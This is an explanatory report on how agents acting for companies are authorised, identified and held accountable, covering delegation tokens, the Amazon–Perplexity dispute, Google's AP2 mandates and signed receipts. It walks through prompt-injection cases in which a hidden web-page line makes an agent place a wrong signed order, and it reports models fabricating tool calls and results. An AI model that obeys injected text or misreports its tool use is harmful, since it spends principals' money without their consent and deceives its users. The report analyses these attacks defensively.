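| Block | Who adds it | Conditions | Highest price allowed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B*₀ | Company | Translation only, today only, at most 200 euros | 200 |
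| *B*₁ | Purchasing agent | This contract only, at most 150 euros | 150 |
| *B*₂ | Sub-agent | This service and order number only, at most 120 euros | 120 |

The service accepts the order only if it meets the conditions in every block, so the price *p* must satisfy *p* ≤ min(200, 150, 120). If a dishonest sub-agent wrote 500 euros in its block, the limit would be min(200, 150, 500) = 150 euros, the same as without that block.

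The signatures prevent anyone from removing a block. The company creates a temporary key pair (*sk*₁, *pk*₁) and uses its permanent key to sign *B*₀ together with *pk*₁. It gives the purchasing agent the signed block and *sk*₁. The purchasing agent creates a second pair, signs *B*₁ and *pk*₂ with *sk*₁, and passes on both blocks and *sk*₂, but not *sk*₁. The sub-agent does the same with *B*₂. To remove *B*₁ and recover the 200-euro limit, the sub-agent would have to sign a replacement with *sk*₁, which it never had. Similarly, the translation service cannot remove *B*₂ and spend the rest elsewhere, because it never had *sk*₂.

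The service needs only the company's permanent public key to check the whole chain, and no agent has to contact an authorization server. In a dispute, the service can prove that the company authorised an order of this kind for up to 200 euros and that the price was within every later limit.

A Biscuit token cannot prove who added its later blocks. The keys that sign them are temporary and do not identify who holds them, so the purchasing agent could have written *B*₂ itself and blamed the sub-agent. An ordinary Biscuit is also a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it can use it, although a thief can do little with one that grants narrow permissions. The sub-agent therefore needs to sign the request with its own key. Biscuit also lets a named outside party sign a block with a permanent key.

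Certificates can identify the parties and limit their authority. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system in which every agent has a certificate that states its key, its model, a hash of its tool list and its limits. An agent may issue certificates to sub-agents, but only with limits no wider than its own, and a counter that falls at every step limits the chain's length. The service checks every certificate in the chain back to a person or organisation. If an agent acquires a new tool, the hash of its tool list changes, and its certificate stops working until somebody authorises the change. The basic check takes about 97 microseconds.

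None of these chains prevents separately authorized orders from adding up to more than the budget. If the purchasing agent hires two sub-agents and gives each a 150-euro token, both can place a 120-euro order. Every check succeeds, and the company has spent 240 euros. Someone has to keep a running total, which a service that receives only one of the orders cannot do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement while the agent is running. In the translation case, the company could require its payment provider to refuse any order that would take the total above 200 euros.

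### What deployed servers and agents use

Most available measurements come from 2025, and they show little use of the stronger methods. In October 2025 the security firm Astrix published an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers. About 88 percent required credentials, 53 percent relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys, and 8.5 percent used OAuth. The analysis covered published code, so it does not measure how often anyone ran these servers, and private company servers may differ.

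In July 2025 the security firm Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without authenticating the caller. Some may still have required a credential to use a tool. A service that receives neither a credential nor a signature can record little more than the caller's network address, so its log may not show which customer called.

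*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public documentation to examine how 30 prominent agents identify themselves to websites. Seven published fixed names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six looked much like an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local network addresses. A fixed name is easy to copy, so verification depends mostly on the network addresses, which identify the operator at best.

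MCP use has grown severalfold since these counts, so the shares may have changed. But the tools for organisations to check one another's agents were still immature in late 2026. Nguyen and Husain searched the public code of several open-source tools for managing agents on 15 October 2026. Where a tool checked an agent's model and software, the check ran within the organisation that ran the agent, and the researchers found no way for an outside service to see the result.

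### The November 2026 IETF meeting

The IETF discussed these problems in several sessions at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on a joint session of two IETF working groups, one that maintains OAuth and another, WIMSE, that develops ways for running programs to identify themselves to programs in other systems.

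An OAuth client identifier may refer to a piece of software, such as a purchasing agent that a thousand companies use, or to one running copy of it. The difference determines whom a translation service can hold responsible for an order. An identifier for the software points to its developer, while an identifier for the running copy can point to the company using it. Sub-agents complicate this because a copy may exist for only a few seconds.

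*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single agent identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An attacker who takes over the operator's systems therefore still cannot pose as a different developer. However, a card that includes more information needs to be reissued more often. The paper describes the design and leaves performance tests and formal proofs to later papers.

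A third session, on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), concerned records of what agents do across several organisations. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF holds to find out whether a subject deserves a working group. Kühlewind (2026) first requested a session in May, arguing that agents acting across many services make auditing harder. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but the session took place in November. The architecture draft the proposers submitted to the IETF covers audit records, ways to carry them with messages, and uses such as financial transactions.

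The proposers need other groups to finish their work first. Kühlewind and a co-proposer told the OAuth group that AUDIT would probably depend on its delegation work, and told the WIMSE group that AUDIT could use its identifiers. Sweeney, an engineer who replied to them, asked for guidance on chains where one step uses a cookie or an API key. Such chains will be common as long as most servers use API keys. If the purchasing agent sends the sub-agent a signed grant but the sub-agent contacts the service with an API key, the service has no signature that covers the order, although the grant still proves what the sub-agent was allowed to do.

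### The people behind the agents

Better identification of agents can expose their users. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for identifiers that show whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. It argued that authorities need this information to find people who use agents to cause harm, but acknowledged the risk to privacy.

Flanagan explains why agents could make this risk worse than ordinary web tracking does. An airline can learn from its website that someone looked at flights, but an agent's request might also reveal that the person needs a flight suited to a medical condition, has little money and wants to attend a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the airline, a pharmacy and a recruiter could combine what they know. A delegation chain adds to the problem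 because it may show who gave the instruction and under what limits.

Some designs intended for accountability give an agent the same identifier at every service. In ATI, the identifier is the hash of the agent's public key, so it stays the same wherever the agent uses that key. A design such as Web Bot Auth can reveal less. If one operator signs the requests of millions of users with the same key, the signature identifies the operator but reveals nothing about the user. A company that runs its own agent does not get this privacy, because the signature identifies the company itself.

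One answer to the objection is to use *pseudonyms*. The agent shows each service a different identifier, and the operator keeps a private list linking them to the customer. The translation service can recognise a returning customer and hold its signed orders, but it cannot match its records with the pharmacy's. If the customer refuses to pay, a court can order the operator to reveal the name. The operator must guard the list to protect the customer, and must keep it and disclose it truthfully to protect the service. In a dispute over 200 euros, going to court for a name may cost more than the amount in dispute.

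Another reply is *selective disclosure*. Flanagan points out that a service can often establish that an agent has the authority to do something without learning who gave it. Zhou uses BBS+ signatures for this. An issuer signs a list of attributes, such as the customer's name, the permitted task and the spending limit. The agent can then reveal only the task and prove that it has a valid signature on the whole list. It can also prove that its limit is at least 120 euros without revealing the limit. Zhou wants to prevent competitors from learning how a firm works from its full list of tools, but the same mathematics can hide a person's name. The version with these proofs, which also includes a cryptographic check on the model, takes 13.8 milliseconds to verify instead of 97 microseconds.

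The service then has proof that an authorised agent placed the order, but doesn't know whom to invoice. Payment in advance solves this for the translation. To deal with harm discovered later, such as fraud committed by an agent using the service, the design must let someone uncover the identity behind the agent, and every user must trust that party not to do so for other reasons. The rest of the request can also reveal who the person is, for example if the name left off the order appears on the first page of the contract.

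### Agents that pass for ordinary users

Besides protecting privacy, an agent may also avoid identifying itself because doing so makes it easy to block. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information from websites. An agent that uses the customer's own browser and account, and gives no other name, avoids such rules.

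Shops have commercial reasons for blocking agents, since an agent that finds and buys the right product sees no advertisements. They also have security reasons. In the complaint that Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon says it needs agents to identify themselves because they can act inside customers' private accounts and put those customers at risk.

That complaint concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025. It alleges that Perplexity released an update to evade the barrier within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist*,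 Kaba (2025) wrote that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Perplexity holds that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop the access while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the customers' permission did not change that.

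On appeal, the dispute depended on which computer contacts Amazon. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which several organisations filed in support of Perplexity, divides Comet into a browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside the browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser contacts Amazon. It sends a cookie, a string that Amazon issued at login to identify the user on later visits. This bearer credential shows that the request came from a logged-in session, but not whether a person or the assistant chose the product, so Amazon cannot use it to prove who made that choice if the customer later denies the order.

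The appeals court lifted the order against Perplexity on 4 August 2026. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its finding that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In the court's view, it was the user who accessed Amazon. The judges limited the ruling to the facts of the case and the meaning of "access" in the hacking law. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September.

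The case then went back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords.

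Disputes may shift to customers under contract law. The appeals court noted that its ruling still lets Amazon regulate access through its user terms. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. When Amazon blocks Muse's users, the message they see already refers to the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

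## From a valid signature to what the user meant

A service can identify its caller correctly and still receive an order that the user did not want. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction.

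Surapani and colleagues describe two levels of proof. *Key-holder non-repudiation* proves that the holder of a private key made a signature, and digital signatures provide it reliably. *Intent non-repudiation* would also prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect. This remains an open problem for agents because a language model stands between the person's instruction and the order.

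Suppose the model reads an instruction *u* along with other material *d*, such as tool descriptions and web pages, and produces an order *m* = *f*(*u*, *d*). The signature Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)) ties the order to a key. If the employee also signed *u* and the operator signed *d*, a judge would know what went into the model and what came out. But whether *m* is what the employee meant depends on what *u* means, which a signature does not establish, so more cryptography cannot solve the problem. Someone who signs a paper contract without reading it creates a similar problem, but that person could have read the contract, whereas the employee may never have seen *m*.

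Many organisations cannot even link an agent's action to a person. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users under limited, revocable authority to keep records of their actions. According to Fortune, it would not expressly require evidence connecting the user's instruction to the outcome across the firms involved.

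### How a web page can cause a signed order

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in text that a model will read as part of its work, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose the purchasing agent compares prices on several translation services' websites. One page contains a line, invisible to human visitors, saying that contracts of this kind require a German version. The agent orders a German translation for 200 euros, and the operator's software signs the whole request with the company's key. The service finds that the key belongs to the company, that the hash of the body matches, and that the price is within the limit.

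The company now has a weak case, even though the employee truthfully says they asked for English. If the service planted the line, it has excellent evidence of an order that it caused. The company's best reply would be a copy of the page as the agent read it, but that copy would come from the operator's own records, and the page may have changed since.

An early version of MCP could make even the record of the instruction misleading. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) analysed the December 2024 specification, which let a server ask the client to run a text through the model and label that text as the user's. Whenever a server used that label, a log of the model's input would have contained a "user" instruction that no user wrote. None of the three host applications examined showed any difference between such a text and one the user had typed. Attacks through this feature succeeded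 58 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the model, but the models date from 2024, so today's rates may be very different.

An agent that falls for an injection is a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The author of the web page had no right to spend the company's money, but the agent did. A service can be a confused deputy too. The translation agent might have access to earlier customers' contracts to keep legal terms consistent. A competitor could order a translation of a document with hidden instructions to copy passages from those contracts into the reply. The service's log would show its own agent opening files it was allowed to open. Here a signed request helps, because the service can prove that the competitor's key signed the hostile text, though the competitor may still say it got the document from someone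 else.

Surapani and colleagues argue that filters for hostile text can't be the main defence. Even a failure rate of a few percent is too high for an irreversible action, since the attacker can try again. They recommend limiting what an agent can do, whatever it has read.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to set such limits and record them as evidence. Google published it in September 2025 and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The user therefore approves a *mandate*, a signed statement of what the agent may do, and the merchant and the bank check the agent's order against it. Deterministic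 code, not a language model, must make these checks.

The agent drafts the mandate and passes it to a *trusted surface*, such as a phone wallet or a part of the agent's app that contains no language model. The surface shows the user the mandate, asks them to confirm it with a fingerprint or similar check, and signs it.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the *credential provider*, which supplies the card or other means of payment and may be a bank or a wallet, and to the merchant's payment processor. The card network may see it too. A *closed* mandate authorises one specific purchase. An *open* mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find. For the translation, the main fields would be:

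| Mandate | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Closed Checkout | Checkout | The service's terms, with its signature |
| Closed Checkout | Checkout hash | A hash of those signed terms |
| Closed Payment | Transaction ID | The same hash |
| Closed Payment | Payee | The translation service |
| Closed Payment | Amount | 20,000 cents, in euros |
| Closed Payment | Payment instrument | The company's card |
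| Open, both kinds | Constraints | The limits that the purchase or payment must meet |
| Open, both kinds | Agent's key | The public key that must match the signature on the closed mandate |

Every mandate also states its type and version, and may include creation and expiry times. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a closed Payment Mandate can include a payment date, the name of a firm that initiates the payment, and risk signals that the trusted surface collected. The bank sees the price and the payee but not the terms, which protects the customer's privacy. In a dispute, the shared hash lets a judge match the two mandates.

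Who signs depends on whether the user is there to approve the final purchase:

| Document | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the checkout | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Not needed | Trusted surface, for the user |
| Closed mandates | Trusted surface, for the user | Agent |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Merchant |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

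Signing "for the user" can mean two things. In one arrangement, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the surface signs with the user's key. In the other, the firm that provides the agent signs with its own key after its app has obtained the user's consent. In the second case, the merchant has proof that the provider vouches for the consent. If the user and the provider later disagree about what the user approved, the signature shows only what the provider claimed.

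AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies what each party must check. The merchant verifies the signatures, compares the checkout hash with the terms it issued, and checks that the order meets the constraints in the open Checkout Mandate. Before releasing a means of payment, the credential provider checks the payment against the amount, payee and any other constraints in the open Payment Mandate. The payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout. If a merchant is unsure whether an order meets the user's limits, it can require the user to return and approve the closed mandates personally. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), which connects AP2 to a standard for online shops, requires the merchant's signature and the mandates once both sides have agreed to use the extension.

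For repeated payments, whoever checks a *budget* constraint must add up the earlier payments, which provides the running total that a chain of delegated tokens lacks. For a single purchase, AP2 relies mostly on the agent's side to avoid using one open mandate twice. The agent must wait for a signed rejection before it tries another purchase, while banks and networks may refuse overlapping orders but do not have to. AP2 does not yet specify how one agent passes a mandate to another, so it does not cover orders placed through a sub-agent.

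### A 200-euro order in the wrong language

Suppose the employee asks the agent to have a Spanish contract translated into English for up to 250 euros, approves the open mandates and leaves for the day. The agent orders a German translation for 200 euros. The checks come out as follows:

| What the software compares | Open mandates | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | This translation service | This translation service | Passes |
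| Product ID and quantity | "contract-translation", 1 | "contract-translation", 1 | Passes |
| Amount | At most 25,000 cents | 20,000 cents | Passes |
| Currency | Euros | Euros | Passes |
| Time | Before 18:00 | 15:20 | Passes |
| Language | No constraint | German | Not checked |

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two constraints on what an agent may buy: a list of merchants and a list of products with quantities. A product matches if its ID is on the list. If a service sells English and German translations as separate products, and only the English one is on the list, it would have to reject an order for German. If it sells one translation product with language as an option, the standard constraints don't rule out German.

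The amount can also be misread. AP2 defines the limit in cents, but one of its examples shows a maximum of 100.50. A developer who follows the example might write 250 to mean 250 euros, and a bank that follows the definition would read it as 2.50 euros.

With these records, the service can prove that it offered a German translation for 200 euros, that the acceptance of those terms was signed with the agent's key, and that the mandates allowed the agent to buy this product at this price. The company can't credibly deny the order or claim that the price exceeded its limit. But the records don't contain the employee's own words, so they would be identical if the employee had typed "German" by mistake, the model had misread the instruction, or a web page had caused the agent to choose German. The company could produce the instruction from its own log, but the model vendor's log would be better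 evidence.

The product's title might help show what the user meant. In AP2's examples, each permitted product has a title as well as an ID, and the signature covers both. If the title in the open mandate was "Contract translation into English", it contradicts the service's signed terms. The software would still accept the order because it compares only the IDs, but a judge can also read the title.

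If the employee had been present, the surface would have displayed the German order, and their approval would have been much stronger evidence. Once a judge has verified all the signatures and hashes, AP2 allows the mandates to serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. That evidence is reliable only if the surface displayed what the mandates contain. In one of AP2's sample requests, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates, so the surface has to check that the two match. Otherwise a manipulated agent could show the employee "English" on the screen while they sign a mandate for German.

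### Published attacks on mandates

Security researchers have concentrated on what happens before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) implemented AP2's procedure for purchases made while the user is present, with separate agents for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider, and attacked it with prompt injection. It argues that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that leads to it, so a manipulated agent can produce a valid transaction that the user did not want. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes five attacks on the protocol and finds that product catalogues, tool results and messages between agents influence a mandate but are not included in the signed record. After such an attack, every signature would be valid, and the mandates would contain no record of the text that caused the purchase.

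Google answers that constraints strictly limit the harm. With the mandates above, a manipulated agent could spend at most 250 euros, and only at the listed service, provided it cannot reuse the mandates. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) objects that this protection depends on how a developer sets up the agent. Version 0.2 came with two sample shopping agents. The one for when the user is absent sets a list of payees and a range of amounts, but the one for when the user is present leaves the constraints empty. A developer who builds on the second sample without adding constraints relies entirely on the user to notice a bad purchase on the screen.

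### The card networks' proposals

The card networks are also working on records of intent. EMVCo, which maintains their shared technical standards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the draft includes "Intent Services", through which the parties to a payment could register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during or after the transaction. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and flag payments that involve them.

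Under AP2, a bank that receives a complaint about the German translation has the Payment Mandate but must get the Checkout Mandate from the merchant or the agent. AP2's designers say an automatic way to fetch it would be very useful, but they have not specified one. A register like EMVCo's could meet this need, but it would not supply the language if the mandate omitted it. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that Visa, Mastercard and the payment firm Ant International are trying to make their agent protocols work together.

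### Asking the user every time

Surapani and colleagues see two ways to connect a signature to what the user intended. One is to have a person approve each consequential action. Many consumers seem to want this for payments. In a PYMNTS survey, 56 percent would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let it authorise a payment.

Approval also stops some attacks. Maloyan and Namiot tested attacks in which one malicious MCP server tried to make an agent misuse another server:

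| Rule for data passing between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user first | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

When the model was told to ask for confirmation but software did not enforce this, 47.2 percent of the attacks still succeeded. Requiring the user's confirmation roughly halved the number of successful attacks and modestly reduced the number of completed tasks, but almost a third of all attacks still succeeded. These tests used the same 2024 models, so the comparison between the rules is more informative than the rates.

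The test did not measure how carefully people review orders after months of use. An employee who approves forty routine orders a day will probably stop reading them, and may then approve the German translation unread. That signature would be as valid as one on an order the employee had read carefully. A record of how long the screen was visible would help a judge distinguish the two cases. AP2 has no dedicated field for this, though a surface could include it among the optional risk signals. Asking only about unusual or expensive orders would make the employee more likely to pay attention to each request, but somebody would have to define "unusual", and a 200-euro translation under a 250-euro limit would probably not qualify.

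### Writing narrower mandates

The company could instead put the language into the mandate. AP2 lets developers define a new constraint if they specify a name, a data format and an exact procedure for checking it. A constraint requiring the target language to equal "en" would be simple, and the service's software would then have to reject the German order and return a signed error.

However, the merchant checks the constraints on the purchase. A service that wants the sale could ignore the language constraint, and the bank would not notice because it sees only the payment. The constraint would still be useful afterwards, because the service would hold a mandate for English alongside its own signed terms for German. The mistake would then be provable and no longer only the company's.

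A narrow mandate works only for requirements that someone anticipated and that software can test. "English" is easy to test, "suitable for a court" is harder, and "carefully revised" has no agreed test. Each added limit also gives the agent less freedom to find a good offer, and if the mandate fixes every detail, the employee has to do the shopping. The agent usually drafts the mandate too, so if it has already read a hostile page, it could propose the language code "de" instead of "en". The employee would then have to catch the error on the screen, but could at least see it because the mandate states the language.

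### Proving that an order fits the instruction

The other route that Surapani and colleagues name is a formal proof that an action falls within the original instruction. Some research systems already provide part of this. CaMeL works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone and runs them in a special interpreter, so text the agent reads later cannot add or change steps. Fides labels each piece of data by its source and blocks untrusted data from reaching sensitive actions. In the translation case, a rule could require that the target language come from the employee's message. The software would then stop an order whose language came from a web page, even if the model had followed the injected instruction.

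Such a rule shows where the word "German" came from, but not that the system understood the employee. If the employee wrote "get this ready for the Berlin office", German might be right, or the Berlin office might work in English. A proof has to start from a precise version of the instruction, which a model or a person has to write. Fortune describes a design in which the agent's provider keeps the original request, converts it into limits that other systems can enforce, and has the user approve the converted version before the agent starts. A judge could then compare the employee's words with the limits, if the provider signed and stored both before the dispute. The service and the judge would also need evidence that the operator ran the checks, because the interpreter runs on the operator's machines.

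## Signed receipts: what they record and who signs them

A mandate or a signed order records what the caller's side wanted before the work started. A *signed receipt* records the call itself, usually with hashes of the input and output. The name is misleading, because a receipt signed only by the service does not prove that the company received anything.

Developers proposed more than a dozen receipt formats for agents in 2025 and 2026. The formats record similar facts and differ mainly in who signs them. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) defines one of these formats, XAIP, and illustrates it with a small translation job that anyone can recompute.

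### One receipt, step by step

In the example, one agent asks another to translate the word "hello" into Japanese. The receipt contains these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| formatVersion | 1 | Which version of the rules applies |
| agentDid | did:web:translator.example | Who ran the tool |
| callerDid | did:web:orchestrator.example | Who delegated the job |
| toolName | translate | Which tool ran |
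| taskHash | a1f15dbb… | Hash of the input |
| resultHash | 125aeadf… | Hash of the output |
| success | true | Whether the call met the executing agent's own test of success |
| latencyMs | 142 | Duration in milliseconds |
| failureType | (empty) | Kind of failure, if any |
| timestamp | 2026-07-02T01:23:45.678Z | Time of completion |
| signature | 1fbf11f9… | Signature of the party that ran the tool |
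| callerSignature | 5dadd877… | Optional signature of the party that delegated the job |

The two identifiers are DIDs (decentralized identifiers), names that software can use to look up a public key. A did:web name points to a key that the owner of a web domain publishes on that domain.

The translation agent's software produces the receipt as follows:

1. It takes the input, which consists of the text "hello" and the target language "ja", writes it in a standard form and computes the SHA-256 hash.
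2. It hashes the output, five Japanese characters.
3. It writes the ten fields from formatVersion to timestamp as one string, in alphabetical order.
4. It signs this string with the translation agent's private key.
5. If the other agent has agreed to co-sign, it sends that agent the same string and receives a second signature. Neither side reveals its private key.

To verify the receipt, a reader rebuilds the string from the fields, looks up both public keys and checks each signature. If either signature fails, the reader must reject the whole receipt. The reader must also reject a correctly signed receipt that breaks the format's rules, such as one that reports both success and a type of failure.

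These checks show who signed the hashes, but a party also needs the original documents to prove what was hashed. If the company and the translation service disagree about the order, a judge can hash each side's version and see which matches taskHash. XAIP has no field for the price, so the receipt covers the 200 euros only if the price was part of the input, as it was in the purchasing agent's order.

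The XAIP draft calls the party that executes the tool the "Agent" and the party that delegated the job the "Caller". When the purchasing agent hires the translation agent, the translation agent is the XAIP Agent and the purchasing agent is the XAIP Caller. The format also works if the service takes no part. In that case, the purchasing agent is the XAIP Agent, the company or another of its agents is the XAIP Caller, and the translation service is only a "Tool", which signs nothing. Such a receipt can have two valid signatures that both come from the company, so a judge has to find out who controls the two keys.

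### Why the exact bytes matter

Swapping the two entries in the input {"text": "hello", "target": "ja"} or removing its spaces doesn't change its meaning, but it does change its hash. If the service hashed one version and the judge another, a genuine receipt would look forged. XAIP therefore requires a *canonical form*, a single permitted way to write each value. It uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published in 2020, which sorts the entries, removes optional spaces and fixes how to write numbers.

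For plain text, XAIP hashes only the characters themselves, so the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba. Software that included the quotation marks would get a hash beginning with 5aa762ae. Accented letters can also cause mismatched hashes, because many have two valid encodings that look identical on screen. A database that converts one encoding into the other can make a signed receipt impossible to verify.

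Hash length also matters. Some early XAIP software shortened hashes from 64 characters to 16, which left 64 bits. Suppose a dishonest service prepares a good translation and a poor one, and makes *k* versions of each through harmless changes such as extra spaces. This gives *k*² pairs, each with a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of having the same hash. The service can therefore expect a match with about 2³², or 4.3 billion, versions of each text, which an ordinary computer can produce. It then delivers the poor version, signs the receipt and later shows the judge the good version, which matches the same hash. With the full 256 bits, it would need about 2¹²⁸ versions of each, which is not feasible.

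xkumakichi now forbids shortened hashes, though until the July revision even the draft's own example contained hashes of the wrong length.

### What a second signature adds

A service could invent an order and sign a receipt for it, but it could not add the company's signature without the company's key. A co-signed receipt therefore helps rebut a claim by the company that it never placed the order. It also helps rebut a claim that the company ordered something else, because both signatures cover the hash of the input.

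The company's signature proves less about the other fields. Before signing, its software should at least confirm that the receipt names the company and describes a job it delegated, for example by recomputing taskHash. XAIP does not require the software to check the result, the duration or the claim of success. The signature means only that the company accepts the receipt as a record of the delegation, so it does not prove that the translation arrived. The two parties could agree that the company will sign only after receiving the translation and comparing it with resultHash.

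Two signatures also do not prove that two independent parties observed the call. An operator that controls both keys can produce both signatures. Separate parties can also collude. For example, a company and a translation service could try to deceive a tax office by co-signing a receipt for a job that never took place, and every check would succeed.

### When one party declines to sign

If an XAIP Caller refuses to co-sign a receipt, the service can still publish it with only its own signature, but the draft advises readers to give such receipts less weight. Readers cannot tell from the receipt why the signature is missing. The calling company may never have placed the order, it may dispute a detail, its software may have been offline, or it may want to be able to deny the order later.

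Co-signing has the same fairness problem as any exchange of signatures, and XAIP includes no trusted third party to solve it. The string the company signs includes the translation only as a hash, so the company may be signing for a text it has not seen. Once the company has signed, the service holds both signatures and can withhold the completed receipt.

Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, reduces the problem by having each side sign its own part of the record:

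1. The company signs the request and its terms before any work begins.
2. The service checks the request against its own rules.
3. The service signs a statement that refers to the request and says whether it did the work, declined or passed the decision to a person.
4. Each side signs an acknowledgement that it received the other's statement.

If the company disappears after the first step, the service still has a signed order. If the service declines, the company can prove it made the request, and the service can prove it responded. An acknowledgement confirms only that a party received the statement, so the company can acknowledge the statement and still dispute its contents.

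The company can also record that it could not confirm delivery of its request, that the service did not countersign in time, or that the service refused. These labels are more informative than a missing signature, but the company writes them itself. A service can still do the work and withhold its statement. Mih suggests that each party register its half of the record with an independent log, and that services lose reputation if they often fail to finish exchanges.

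### Catching a model that invents results

Receipts can also help the employee, who knows about the call only from the model's report. The model might report a call it never made or misstate what a tool returned. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that checks such reports against receipts signed by the agent's *runtime*, the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls.

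After each call, the runtime stores a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the number of results and key facts such as email senders. It authenticates the receipt with a MAC, using a secret key that the model never sees. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's number. In its report, it must label each claim as tool output, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. A checker then compares the claims with the receipts. It flags a claim if the model reports five emails when the receipt records three, or cites a receipt that does not exist.

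Basu tested the system on 1,800 prepared cases in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 errors of each type:

| Planted error | Caught with receipts | Caught by a classifier without receipts |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| A false report that nothing was found | 91.3% | 60% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
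| A wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| An inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

The system wrongly flagged 4 percent of the correct cases, compared with 10 percent for the classifier, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the rates for the six equally common types average about 87 percent. Basu acknowledges that the planted errors may be easier to catch than those that models make on their own.

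Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular text. Basu objects that these proofs take minutes per query and do not detect fabricated claims, because a model can run correctly and still produce a false statement.

The published formula for the MAC covers the hashes but not the number of results or the extracted facts, so someone with access to the stored receipts could change those fields without invalidating the MAC. A checker that kept the raw output could still detect the change by comparing the fields with that output.

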